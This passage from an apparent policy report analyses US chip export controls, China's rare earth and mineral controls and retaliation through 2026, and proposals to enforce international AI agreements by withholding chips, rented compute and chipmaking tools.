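China's Foreign Ministry responded on 17 November, calling the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and promising "necessary measures" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The same day, the Commerce Ministry said more explicitly that China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). When Washington closed other gaps in the chip controls in June, the ministry had protested but made no threats (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026).

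China could have retaliated easily by letting its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States resume. It had imposed the ban in December 2024 in response to earlier chip controls, then suspended it until 27 November 2026. On 24 November the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension, in line with the rest of the trade truce. Shortly afterwards a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

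| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The US rule takes effect |
| 24 November 2026 | China extends its suspension of the mineral ban |
| December 2026 | Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Florida |
| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce, including the suspension, runs out |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments on the US rule close |
| 17 February 2027 | Existing rentals above the threshold need a licence |

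The extension may have had little to do with chips. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thinks China had probably planned it before Nvidia reinstated Huang later in November, though the early announcement could have been a message to Trump. Xi also wants calm relations with the United States before the Communist Party congress of 2027. China would have had these reasons for restraint even if the rule had been very damaging.

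Still, the rule may do China little harm, given the exemptions, the chips in Hong Kong, and Beijing's willingness to forgo American chips to help its own industry. But if Beijing expected no harm, it had no need to go beyond its June protest and threaten countermeasures. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told reporters that the response would depend on how much the American measures hurt Chinese companies, which suggests that the ministry did not yet know how much harm to expect.

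Beijing also has good reason to doubt enforcement. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel et al., 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, equivalent to roughly a million H100s, reached China despite the bans. That looks high, since IAPS's figures imply a total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for all the advanced compute in China, but even half as many would be a serious failure of enforcement. Trump had already reversed the H20 ban, and after the rule came out he lobbied Nvidia to bring back Huang, a leading advocate of selling chips to China. Wilder called the president's support for Huang "a huge victory" for the Chinese. Zhou said that different American agencies have "different practices" and that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted.

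That patience is hard to distinguish from postponed retaliation. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce and "retains a re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further. China extended the suspension only until January, so it could still threaten a mineral ban at the December summit. It made no permanent concession, and existing rentals could continue in the meantime.

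Doubt about enforcement, together with postponement, explains the evidence better than the idea that the rule is harmless, since both give Beijing a reason to wait and maintain its threat. But the truce expires more than five weeks before the licence deadline, so China will have to decide about the minerals again before it knows how Washington will treat existing rentals. If BIS then refuses most licences and China keeps supplying the minerals through the spring, the case that the rule harmed China little will look much stronger.

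## China's mineral controls against the United States

In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven metals, and within weeks carmakers in the United States, Europe and Asia were running short of magnets. By November the United States, the major power China had targeted, had given ground by easing or suspending several of its own technology restrictions.

### The ban of December 2024

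On 2 December 2024 the United States restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. China responded the next day with *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), which contained no demands of the United States. The notice barred Chinese firms, in principle, from selling gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials to the United States. It also made it illegal under Chinese law for anyone abroad to pass Chinese supplies on to American buyers, and barred sales to the American military of all dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

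Gallium is used in radio chips and lasers, germanium in optical fibre and infrared lenses, and antimony in flame retardants, batteries and ammunition. The United States imported only about $15 million of gallium metal (Schnebele 2026, *Gallium*) and about $66 million of germanium (Tolcin 2026, *Germanium*) in 2025. The US Geological Survey estimated in November 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on the two metals could cost the American economy $3.4 billion, which is about 40 times the value of those imports but only about 0.01 percent of American output.

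The table adds the survey's figures for antimony, from Klochko (2026), in *Antimony*.

| Mineral | China's share of world output | US imports, 2024 | US imports, 2025 | Average price per kilogram, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium (metal) | 99% | 11 tons | 25 tons | $439, then $580 |
| Germanium (metal and dioxide) | Largest producer, share uncertain | 32 tons | 24 tons | $1,991, then $4,100 (metal) |
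| Antimony (metal and oxide) | 36% of mining | 28,900 tons | 43,500 tons | $23, then $55 |

The ban made all three minerals more expensive, but only germanium imports fell. American buyers had been getting most of their gallium metal from Canada, Japan and Germany even before the ban. Since China produces nearly all the world's new gallium, those countries had probably refined Chinese metal or recovered gallium from scrap. As with Western goods in Russia, small items that many traders handle were hard to keep from a determined buyer. China won no visible concession from the ban for eleven months.

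### Licences for seven rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that occur together in ores and are hard to separate. Their most valuable use is in strong magnets, which drive the motors in electric cars, robots and missiles. These magnets contain neodymium and praseodymium, which China left uncontrolled. Many also need a little dysprosium or terbium to keep working at high temperatures. On 4 April 2025, China began requiring export licences for both, for samarium, gadolinium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, and for magnets containing any of the seven. The requirement applied to buyers everywhere, but it came two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world.

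China stood to lose little revenue. The United States imported $168 million of rare earth compounds and metals in 2024, and China supplied about 71 percent of these imports in recent years (Johnston, *Rare Earths*, 2026). That suggests Chinese sales of about $120 million, or 0.03 percent of China's goods exports to the United States. Magnets would add to the figure, but China soon resumed selling them.

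China's share of the rare earth industry grows at each step of production. The country mines about 69 percent of the world's rare earths, refines 91 percent and makes 94 percent of the most common type of strong magnet, according to *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*, a paper for the British think tank RUSI (Sanderson 2026). A new mine elsewhere therefore helps little if its ore still has to go to China for separation. The United States relied entirely on China for some of the seven elements. All its recorded imports of terbium and lutetium came from China (Johnston 2026, *Rare Earths (Heavy)*), as did 70 percent of its yttrium imports. Other countries had made nearly all the remaining yttrium from material processed in China (Johnston 2026, *Yttrium*).

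The shortage came quickly. American imports of Chinese magnets fell to 46 tons in May, according to S&P Global, which describes carmakers as panicking. Some manufacturers had about a week's stock. The economist Simon Evenett writes in *Divide and Rule?* (2026) that Suzuki suspended production of one model in Japan and Indian carmakers cut output. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week. A rare earth executive told Sanderson that a ship carrying magnets to General Motors had turned back mid-voyage.

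Japan had also used licensing against South Korea in 2019, but it hardly slowed production. Japanese photoresist kept arriving while Korean chipmakers built up months of stock, whereas Chinese magnet shipments dropped at once and the carmakers had almost no stock. Carmakers also cannot finish a car without the magnets in its motors, however cheap those magnets are. The Hausmann model of the Russian export bans leaves out this kind of bottleneck.

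China's motives were mixed. It imports much of its heavy rare earth ore from Myanmar, where fighting had cut shipments by 89 percent in the year to March 2025. Sanderson suggests China may have wanted to keep scarce material at home. Beijing also learns from licence applications which foreign firms use its metals and for what. Both motives would give China reason to keep requiring licences even if the trade war ended, but neither explains why it approved more of them once talks made progress.

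### Chip design software for minerals

The tariff truce of 12 May did not end the shortage. American officials complained that China was approving licences too slowly, and later that month BIS retaliated by restricting chip design software. Siemens was sent a letter dated 23 May, and Synopsys received one on 29 May. These two firms and Cadence together hold more than 70 percent of the Chinese market for this software, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). Washington also held back exports of jet-engine parts and ethane, a raw material for plastics.

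The US curbs on chip design software were also narrow, but the suppliers had much more at stake than China's rare earth exporters. Synopsys made about 16 percent of its sales in China in its previous financial year, and Cadence about 12 percent. After talks in London in June, China agreed to ease rare earth exports and the United States agreed to roll back some of its technology restrictions (TechSpot, *US lifts chip design software export ban to China*). Synopsys (2025) announced on 2 July that BIS had withdrawn the software curbs with immediate effect. Siemens had resumed sales to Chinese customers by 3 July (Hemmelgarn 2025, *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*). Magnet shipments to the United States returned to their 2024 average in July.

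The curbs may have helped restart magnet shipments, in which case American coercion succeeded. They lasted about forty days, too short to do Chinese chip designers much harm, though the designers could not know that in May. But the United States only regained access to magnets it had been able to buy freely in March. In exchange, it gave up a restriction that would have been useful for denying China technology, and the Chinese licensing system stayed in place. Later in July, Washington also promised to license Nvidia's H20.

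### The October rules and the truce

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to companies that listed firms own by half or more. Evenett says it would have added thousands of Chinese businesses to the American blacklist. Ten days later China announced the broadest mineral controls it had ever attempted:

- Five more rare earths would need licences: europium, holmium, erbium, thulium and ytterbium.
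- Foreign firms would need Chinese approval to export magnets made outside China if Chinese heavy rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. A $10,000 shipment of German magnets would qualify if it contained $10 worth.
- The same would apply to magnets made with Chinese technology, and China would restrict exports of the technology itself.
- China would refuse most applications for military uses and judge those for advanced chips one by one.

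Chinese lawyers compared this to the American foreign direct product rule, which the MATCH Act also relies on. Most of the foreign provisions were to start on 1 December. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, but three weeks after the announcement he and Xi Jinping met near Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a one-year truce.

The United States had good reason to believe the October threat, because China had stopped shipments in the spring. China's hints in 2019, during the first trade war, had achieved less. Xi visited a magnet factory and state media asked whether rare earths might become a weapon, but no cut-off followed. By 2025 China had an export control law and new regulations on dual-use goods, and had recently shown that it would stop shipments. It never had to impose the October rules, which fits Drezner's view that much successful coercion happens before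 sanctions begin.

The truce covered tariffs and fentanyl as well as minerals. The table groups the main American concessions of 2025 by their apparent cause.

| American step | Chinese step | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Cut tariffs by 115 points (May) | Made an equal cut | Mainly tariffs, perhaps helped by the mineral shortage |
| Lifted the design-software curbs (July) | Eased rare earth licensing | Minerals |
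| Agreed to license the H20 (July) | Resumed magnet sales | Minerals, at least in part |
| Suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year (November) | Suspended the October rules for a year | Minerals |
| Dropped the threatened 100 percent tariff | Suspended the October rules | Minerals |
| Cut the fentanyl tariff from 20 to 10 percent | Promised tighter control of chemicals used to make the drug | Fentanyl and tariffs |
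| Kept 24 points of other tariffs suspended | Suspended its retaliatory tariffs | Tariffs |

The best-documented exchange is that of the Affiliates Rule for the October rules, which the White House described as a trade, according to Fortune (2025). The case that the May truce was a similar exchange is weaker. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says in *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* that the administration sought the truce to restart mineral exports, but both governments also wanted relief from tariffs that had stopped much of their trade.

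Only some of the entries were real losses for the United States. Washington had imposed the software curbs and threatened the 100 percent tariff in response to the mineral controls, so dropping them only undid its own retaliation. But it had adopted the H20 ban and the Affiliates Rule to keep technology from China. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia chips had reached China partly through affiliates that were not on the American list. If the Affiliates Rule had not been suspended, it might have stopped some of that trade, depending on who owned those affiliates.

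China gave up less than the table suggests. The October rules it suspended were three weeks old and mostly not yet in force. It also suspended the 2024 ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, but kept the April licence requirements and the ban on supplying the American military. China has since extended both suspensions into January 2027. The suspension of the 2024 ban lasts until 27 January, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), not 10 January, as The Straits Times implied.

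### What reached American buyers after the truce

The White House said in 2025 that China had agreed to "effectively eliminate" its controls. By May 2026, the White House had dropped that phrase (Benchmark Mineral Intelligence, *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing*, 2026).

Trade data support the more modest description. Evenett compared Chinese exports from November 2025 to April 2026 with the same months in the four previous years. China shipped about a quarter more magnets to the world than usual but 9 percent fewer to the United States. The European Union received its largest magnet shipments of the period. Weak American demand or tariffs on Chinese goods could explain some of the difference, so the figures do not prove that China discriminated against the United States.

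Magnet shipments to the United States have since recovered further, reaching a typical monthly level in September 2026 for the second time in three months, according to Silverado's *Rare Earth Trade Report (October 2026)* (2026). Shipments of the controlled metals and compounds have not recovered. China sold the United States 333 tons of yttrium in the eight months before the controls and only 17 tons in the rest of 2025. Jet engine makers use yttrium in coatings that protect parts from heat, and CSIS reports that they were rationing it. American imports of all Chinese rare earth compounds and metals averaged 19.3 tons a month from November 2025 to September 2026, about a quarter of the level before the controls, according to CSIS figures that 정 cites.

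Beijing can therefore claim to have kept the truce while supplying the United States less than it supplies other countries. It also kept retaliating against individual companies. In June 2026 the Pentagon labelled several leading Chinese technology firms as linked to China's military. China then barred dual-use exports to ten American firms, including the rare earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth (Seth, 2026, *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?*).

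### Retaliation as a cost of chip controls

The United States could easily afford Nvidia's losses from the H20 ban, and the Affiliates Rule would probably also have cost American exporters less than a general break in trade. But after the spring of 2025, officials weighing either measure also had to consider that China's mineral controls could idle car plants and delay aircraft engines. Those losses fall on industries that sell no chips to China and gain nothing from US export controls, so more companies have a reason to lobby against those controls.

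Sales figures alone are therefore a poor guide to what a sanction costs the country imposing it. As in the invented example, retaliation can make an inexpensive measure not worth imposing, and China could retaliate by withholding goods worth little to it. CSIS concludes that China's mineral controls have repeatedly restrained the United States from using its tariffs, blacklists and export controls. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy says the controls have "blunted" US trade policy towards China.

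Despite this restraint, the United States took two steps that risked a Chinese response. The Pentagon went ahead with its list in June 2026, and BIS issued the rule on rented computing in November. China's controls also harmed China beyond its lost mineral sales, because Washington retaliated with software restrictions and threatened a tariff that would have affected all Chinese exports. Each government can now hurt the other with little loss to itself, so each has to expect that a small measure may grow into a larger dispute.

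It is harder to explain why the United States made concessions over a mineral shortage when Russia did not yield to much larger losses. There is no reliable estimate of the total American loss, but the known stoppages were brief and affected a small part of the economy. The concessions were also small, since Nvidia wanted to sell the H20 and Washington could reinstate the Affiliates Rule later. Drezner's model predicts moderate concessions when a sanction hurts the target much more than the sender and the two expect further disputes. China got concessions of about that size, and there is no sign that the same pressure could have made the United States abandon its chip controls altogether.

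### New mines and refineries

CSIS argues that the controls have backfired on China by driving its customers to look for other suppliers. It counts more than $7.3 billion that the American government has committed to rare earth mines, refineries and magnet factories at home and abroad. Sanderson counts only equity, loans and direct grants to companies, and gets almost $3 billion. Either sum is many times what the United States spends on rare earth compounds and metals in a year.

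The largest early deal was with MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine in California. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought $400 million of its shares and guaranteed it at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. The average market price that year was $69. China can lower world prices by raising its production quotas, which would ruin a competitor without such a guarantee.

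The United States produced 8,900 tons of rare earth compounds and metals in 2025, about twice as much as in 2024. Imports grew faster, by 169 percent in weight, so the country's dependence on them rose from 53 to 67 percent of consumption. The total value of imports fell slightly, so most of the extra tonnage was cheap material, and the percentage is a poor measure of dependence for the metals that were in short supply.

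Progress is slower for heavy rare earths. At least five American companies were developing plants to separate them in 2025, but none was steadily producing commercial quantities. According to an industry expert whom Sanderson cites, companies have announced or begun building plants in the United States that could make up to 50,000 tons of strong magnets a year by 2030. That would far exceed current imports of about 3,000 tons, though many of these plants may never open.

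Other minerals should be easier to replace. One company began mining antimony in Montana in 2025, and another started building a mine in Idaho. In January 2026 the Pentagon gave the refiner 5N Plus $18.1 million to expand its germanium plant in Utah to 20 tons a year (Project Blue's *USA bolsters downstream germanium refining capabilities for military applications* (2026)). That is close to the 21 tons of germanium metal the United States imported in the last year before the ban took full effect, but the plant will still need a source of raw germanium.

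Japan has been trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths for much longer. China cut off its supply in 2010 after a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese patrol vessels in disputed waters, and the price of dysprosium oxide rose from $91 a kilogram in early 2009 to $2,377 in August 2011. The Japanese government then invested $250 million in the Australian miner Lynas. About fourteen years later, in May 2025, Lynas became the first company outside China to produce dysprosium oxide commercially. In January 2026 Japan still bought about 76 percent of its rare earths from China.

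That month China banned dual-use exports to Japan's military, after the Japanese prime minister spoke of defending Taiwan. Japan had spent years trying to reduce its vulnerability, but its imports of the controlled metals and compounds from China still fell from more than 100 tons a month in late 2025 to none in January and 7.1 tons in February (Silverado, 2026).

The United States is spending more than Japan did and can buy from Lynas, so it may not need fourteen years. But its first deadline is 1 January 2027, when American defence contractors must stop using Chinese rare earth magnets, and CSIS doubts that other suppliers will have enough capacity by then.

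## Proposals to enforce AI agreements by withholding chips and tools

The United States and China have withheld chips, software and minerals to slow each other down or to bargain over trade. Several researchers want to enforce an international agreement on AI development by controlling access to AI inputs. Only states that joined and kept the agreement could buy advanced chips.

### What the proposals would withhold

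The survey *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites an early proposal of this kind, *International governance of civilian AI* (August 2023), by Robert Trager and eleven co-authors. It called for an international organisation that would certify countries, not companies, for how well they oversee AI. Member states would ban imports of uncertified countries' goods if they were made using AI, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips. As more industries use AI, the import ban would cover more trade, so it could become a broad measure with the credibility problem of an embargo, while the chip ban would stay narrow.

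*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024), which appeared online in July 2025, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that relies on chips and the most advanced machines for making them. The agreement is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to states that accept international safeguards. A new International AI Agency would similarly write safety rules for AI and check whether states follow them. The relevant chips make up only about one in 400,000 of all chips, and very few countries control their supply. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely start with American allies and without China.

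The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop anyone from building AI far better than people at every mental task until someone can show how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist yet. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. It also requires owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a facility that inspectors can monitor.

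Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but buying chipmaking tools would require approval from an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues propose stricter rules for tools because chips last only a few years, while a state that joined, built a chip industry and then left could keep making chips for many years.

| Proposal | What it withholds | Trigger | Who decides |
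|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and co-authors | Imports made with AI; possibly exports of specialised chips | A country lacks certification | The organisation certifies; each member state enforces |
| Belfield | Large quantities of the best AI chips, and the machines to make them | A state does not meet the safeguards | The agency checks; the supplier states refuse sales, and can resume them |
| Scher and colleagues | AI chips and chipmaking tools | A state stays outside the agreement | The rule applies automatically |
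| Scher and colleagues | Existing AI hardware; possibly trade, through sanctions | A member breaks the agreement | The Executive Council, by consensus |

Withholding goods is only an early step in the draft treaty. If sanctions fail, a member may take "protective actions", including sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, against a state that is trying to build superintelligence.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, including this draft treaty. Three would restrict exports of AI chips, and two would restrict chipmaking equipment. The paper lists only the draft treaty as restricting outsiders' access to rented compute, though Scher and colleagues mention that as an optional extra. The comparison covers how to prevent and detect violations but not how other states should respond to them.

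### Granting access in order to threaten it

A government cannot deter anyone by threatening a ban it already enforces. The United States bars sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine there, so China would not lose access to either by breaking an AI agreement.

In the earlier invented example, the target stood to lose 20 units from a narrow ban and thought it 90 percent likely that the sender would impose it. If the ban is already in force, breaking the agreement adds nothing to the target's losses. If the sender first lifts the ban, the expected loss from a breach is 18 again. If it lifts only part of the ban, giving the target access worth 8 units, the expected loss is 7.2, too little to deter a breach worth 15. To make a useful threat, the sender must therefore restore much of the access it was denying.

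Proponents accept this and treat access as a reward. Belfield points out that his agreement would give China a way to get the chip controls loosened, which the controls at the time did not. The draft treaty gives countries a reason to join by letting members own and make AI chips under supervision. Neither idea needs new technology, since governments already issue export licences.

The reward may not be large enough. Beijing has kept out most of the H200s that Washington licensed, so an offer of more Nvidia chips may not attract it much. It would probably value EUV machines more, because they would help it make its own chips. But they are also the reward Washington would least want to give, because they would keep working if the agreement collapsed. The American defence bill may also soon ban Blackwell sales to China, which would leave a president less to offer.

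China would also have to believe that complying with an agreement would protect its access to chips. In 2025 the United States banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then agreed within three months to license them, though China had not changed how it used AI. If China expects to lose access whatever it does, the threat of losing it gives China little reason to comply.

### Chips that are already installed

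A ban on new chips leaves the old ones running. Suppose that every chip works for exactly four years, and that two states have each doubled their compute purchases every year. Each bought 10, 20, 40 and 80 units over the last four years, so each has 150. One then breaks an agreement and can't buy any more, while its rival keeps doubling its purchases.

| Years after the ban | Rival's compute | Target's compute | Target's share of rival's | Share if purchases had been constant |
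|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 300 | 140 | 47% | 75% |
| 2 | 600 | 120 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 80 | 7% | 25% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

If purchases grow, the target is about 1.1 years behind its rival after one year, 2.3 after two and 3.9 after three. Most of the early gap comes from the rival's growth, since the target still has 93 percent of its original compute after one year and 80 percent after two. Any chips the target made at home would narrow the gap.

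How much this matters depends on why the target broke the agreement. A state that wants to keep up in a long commercial race would suffer within a year. Belfield has such a race in mind when he argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, because new generations make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months.

A state needs much less time to train one dangerous model. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, 10,000 H100s would reach it in about 28 hours and could complete a run 100 times as large in about four months. By then, the target in the example would have lost only about 2 percent of its compute.

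The draft treaty would also weaken Belfield's argument, because the measures that make superintelligence harder to build would make a ban on new chips slower to hurt the target. The treaty restricts research into better AI chips and lets the Executive Council cap how many chips the world makes each year. If chips stop improving and production barely grows, old chips lose value only as they wear out. The last column of the table then applies, and the target still has three quarters of its rival's compute after a year.

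One reply is to start with the measures that take effect soonest. The owner of a data centre can end a customer's access to rented chips the same day, and refusing parts and service for chipmaking machines would reduce output within months. Scher and colleagues say that members could ban outsiders from renting chips if necessary. But rented chips probably make up little more than a third of China's advanced compute, and a cut-off would not affect the chips China owns. The United States already restricts large rentals, so part of this threat has already been carried out.

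Another reply is to build chips that need a new digital licence at regular intervals to keep working. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) describes one design in which a chip whose licence has expired falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. If all of the target's chips worked this way, its compute would drop from 150 units to 1.5 as soon as the licences expired. The draft treaty allows for such devices, which would let the Executive Council disable chips if it could not verify that their owner was complying. Scher and colleagues also suggest switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chip clusters, but they leave these out of the draft.

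### China, the United States or a host country as the violator

The same inputs give other states very different amounts of leverage, depending on who breaks the agreement.

| Violator | Who could withhold what | What weakens the threat |
|---|---|---|
| China | The United States: AI chips and design software. The Netherlands and Japan: chipmaking machines, parts and service. South Korea: memory. Owners of data centres abroad: rented compute | Senders already restrict much of this. China makes some AI chips and can retaliate with minerals |
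| The United States | Taiwan: the manufacture of most advanced American chips. The Netherlands: EUV machines, parts and service. South Korea: memory. Japan: chipmaking machines and materials. China: rare earths and other minerals | The United States has the largest stock of AI chips. Its allies depend on its customers and its military protection |
| A state that hosts foreign data centres, such as Malaysia | The United States: new AI chips. Foreign cloud companies: software, support and further investment | The state could seize installed chips or buy Chinese ones |

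If an agreement were enforced against China, the countries withholding supplies would be those that already take part in the export controls on chips and chipmaking machines. They would face the same disagreements over who bears the cost, and China could again threaten their factories with a magnet shortage. The agreement would help only if it first gave China benefits it wanted to keep.

The United States seems vulnerable to a cut-off by its allies, since Nvidia depends on TSMC in Taiwan, and TSMC depends on ASML. Belfield discusses this leverage in a different setting, an American project to build advanced AI without the allies. He thinks they could slow it by keeping their chips, machines and researchers for a project of their own. But he doubts that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could defend themselves against China if Washington withdrew its protection in response. TSMC would also lose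 its largest customers, which are American.

China is the more plausible country to impose such sanctions on the United States. It does not depend on American protection, and its mineral export controls won concessions in 2025, though modest ones. But a shortage of minerals such as yttrium would be unlikely to stop a president who broke an AI agreement because he believed that superintelligence would settle the contest with China.

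The draft treaty's voting rules add to the problem. The Executive Council acts only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself or a surprise inspection of a suspected site on its territory. If either broke the agreement, the other would have to decide alone, or with its allies, what to withhold. Governments already do this without an agreement, although the draft would give them better information about each other's chips.

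The threat to withhold chips is strongest against a host country. Belfield worries about "compute havens", states that would attract AI developers with lax rules, much as tax havens attract companies. Such a state has no advanced chip industry and needs new chips to keep its customers. Nvidia could probably sell the withheld chips elsewhere, so the sender would lose little. The host would mostly gain rent by breaking the rules, which is worth far less to it than a decisive military advantage would be to a major power. All four premises of the argument for narrow threats could therefore hold. The US government already makes this threat in its November rule on rented compute.

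Withholding chips would therefore work best against the states least able to build superintelligence. It would still be useful, because an agreement between major powers would fail if developers could move to a third country.

### Stockpiling before a breach

A state that plans to break an agreement can buy extra chips first, and the access it gained by joining would make this easier. Suppose the target in the example buys twice the usual amount in the year before its breach.

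| Years after the ban | Growing purchases, no stockpile | Growing purchases, with stockpile | Constant purchases, no stockpile | Constant purchases, with stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 73% | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 33% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 7% | 13% | 25% | 50% |

The figures show the target's compute as a share of its rival's. When purchases are growing fast, doubling them for a year softens the ban but still leaves the target far behind by the third year. When purchases are constant, the stockpile delays the ban's effect by a full year. Chips kept in storage would also last longer than four years.

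*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024; published online in 2025) considers agreements in which countries share control over chip exports, and finds that it is difficult to make them robust against a country that later decides to break them. Stockpiling is one reason to agree. Another is that the country that breaks the agreement may itself be a supplier, and so control some of the goods that the others meant to withhold.

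Delivering chips gradually would keep the problem from getting worse but would not solve it, because the target would still have the chips it has already installed. Belfield's argument depends on companies needing to buy new chips continually, and suppliers could increase that dependence by delivering small batches. The draft treaty's production cap would have a similar effect, since it is meant to allow for replacing old chips and modest growth but not for stockpiling. In the example, selling the target no more than its usual amount would keep it in the columns without a stockpile.

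Suppliers also need to know how many chips a state has. Belfield proposes a registry that records every advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. He thinks it could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The draft treaty would require each member to update its list of chip clusters every 90 days and to give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. A sudden rise in purchases would then be visible before a breach, while suppliers could still stop deliveries. But the six companies could not report the chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes, so China would have to register those itself.

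Older chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. They judge that investigators could find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100s if the owners were not hiding them. But nobody could rule out deliberately hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A hidden site with 10,000 could do the four-month training run described above without anyone knowing there was a breach to punish.

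### Which replies rest on existing technology

Ansari rates twenty ways of governing AI hardware by how close they are to use. The table applies those ratings to the replies above.

| Reply | What it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Make chip sales a reward for compliance | Export licensing | In use |
| Cut off rented compute first | Control of customers' access by cloud companies | In use |
| Inspect declared data centres | Inspectors and the host state's consent | Possible now |
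| Track new chips | Chip identities and a shared registry | Needs engineering but no new research |
| Check where a chip is | Software that times the chip's replies to known servers | Needs engineering; versions that resist tampering need research |
| Switch off installed chips | Secure hardware that requires a regular licence | Needs research and development |

The surveys agree that a registry is achievable. Scher and Thiergart estimate that setting one up would take less than a year. Setting aside legal and political obstacles, Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible to track new chips from the factory because so few companies can make them. Location checks rely on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light, so a chip that takes too long to reply cannot be where its owner says it is. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers for these checks would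 cost less than $1 million over several years.

Most of the technology for gradual delivery and for cutting off rented compute exists or is nearly ready. These measures control the chips a state buys or rents, but only the off-switch would quickly disable chips it already owns, and that technology is the least ready. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, combine export controls, registries and expiring licences in a plan for a global "Pause Button", and acknowledge that the parts that require hardware changes are not ready to deploy.

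Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and another four years for it to spread widely. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about adding it to existing chips. They think this might take one to two years once the technology works, if governments know where the chips are. A state that owns the chips could try to disable the switch, but Ansari argues that the switch need not be impossible to break, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find.

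Politics may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged security flaws in the H20, and they would be even warier of a chip openly designed to let foreigners switch it off. Some designs would require several governments to approve a shutdown, but Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such a system in detail. By the estimate Ansari cites, these chips would become widespread between about 2032 and 2034 if development began now. China may have lithography machines that match today's DUV models by about 2030, so it might need foreign chips less by the time suppliers could switch them off.
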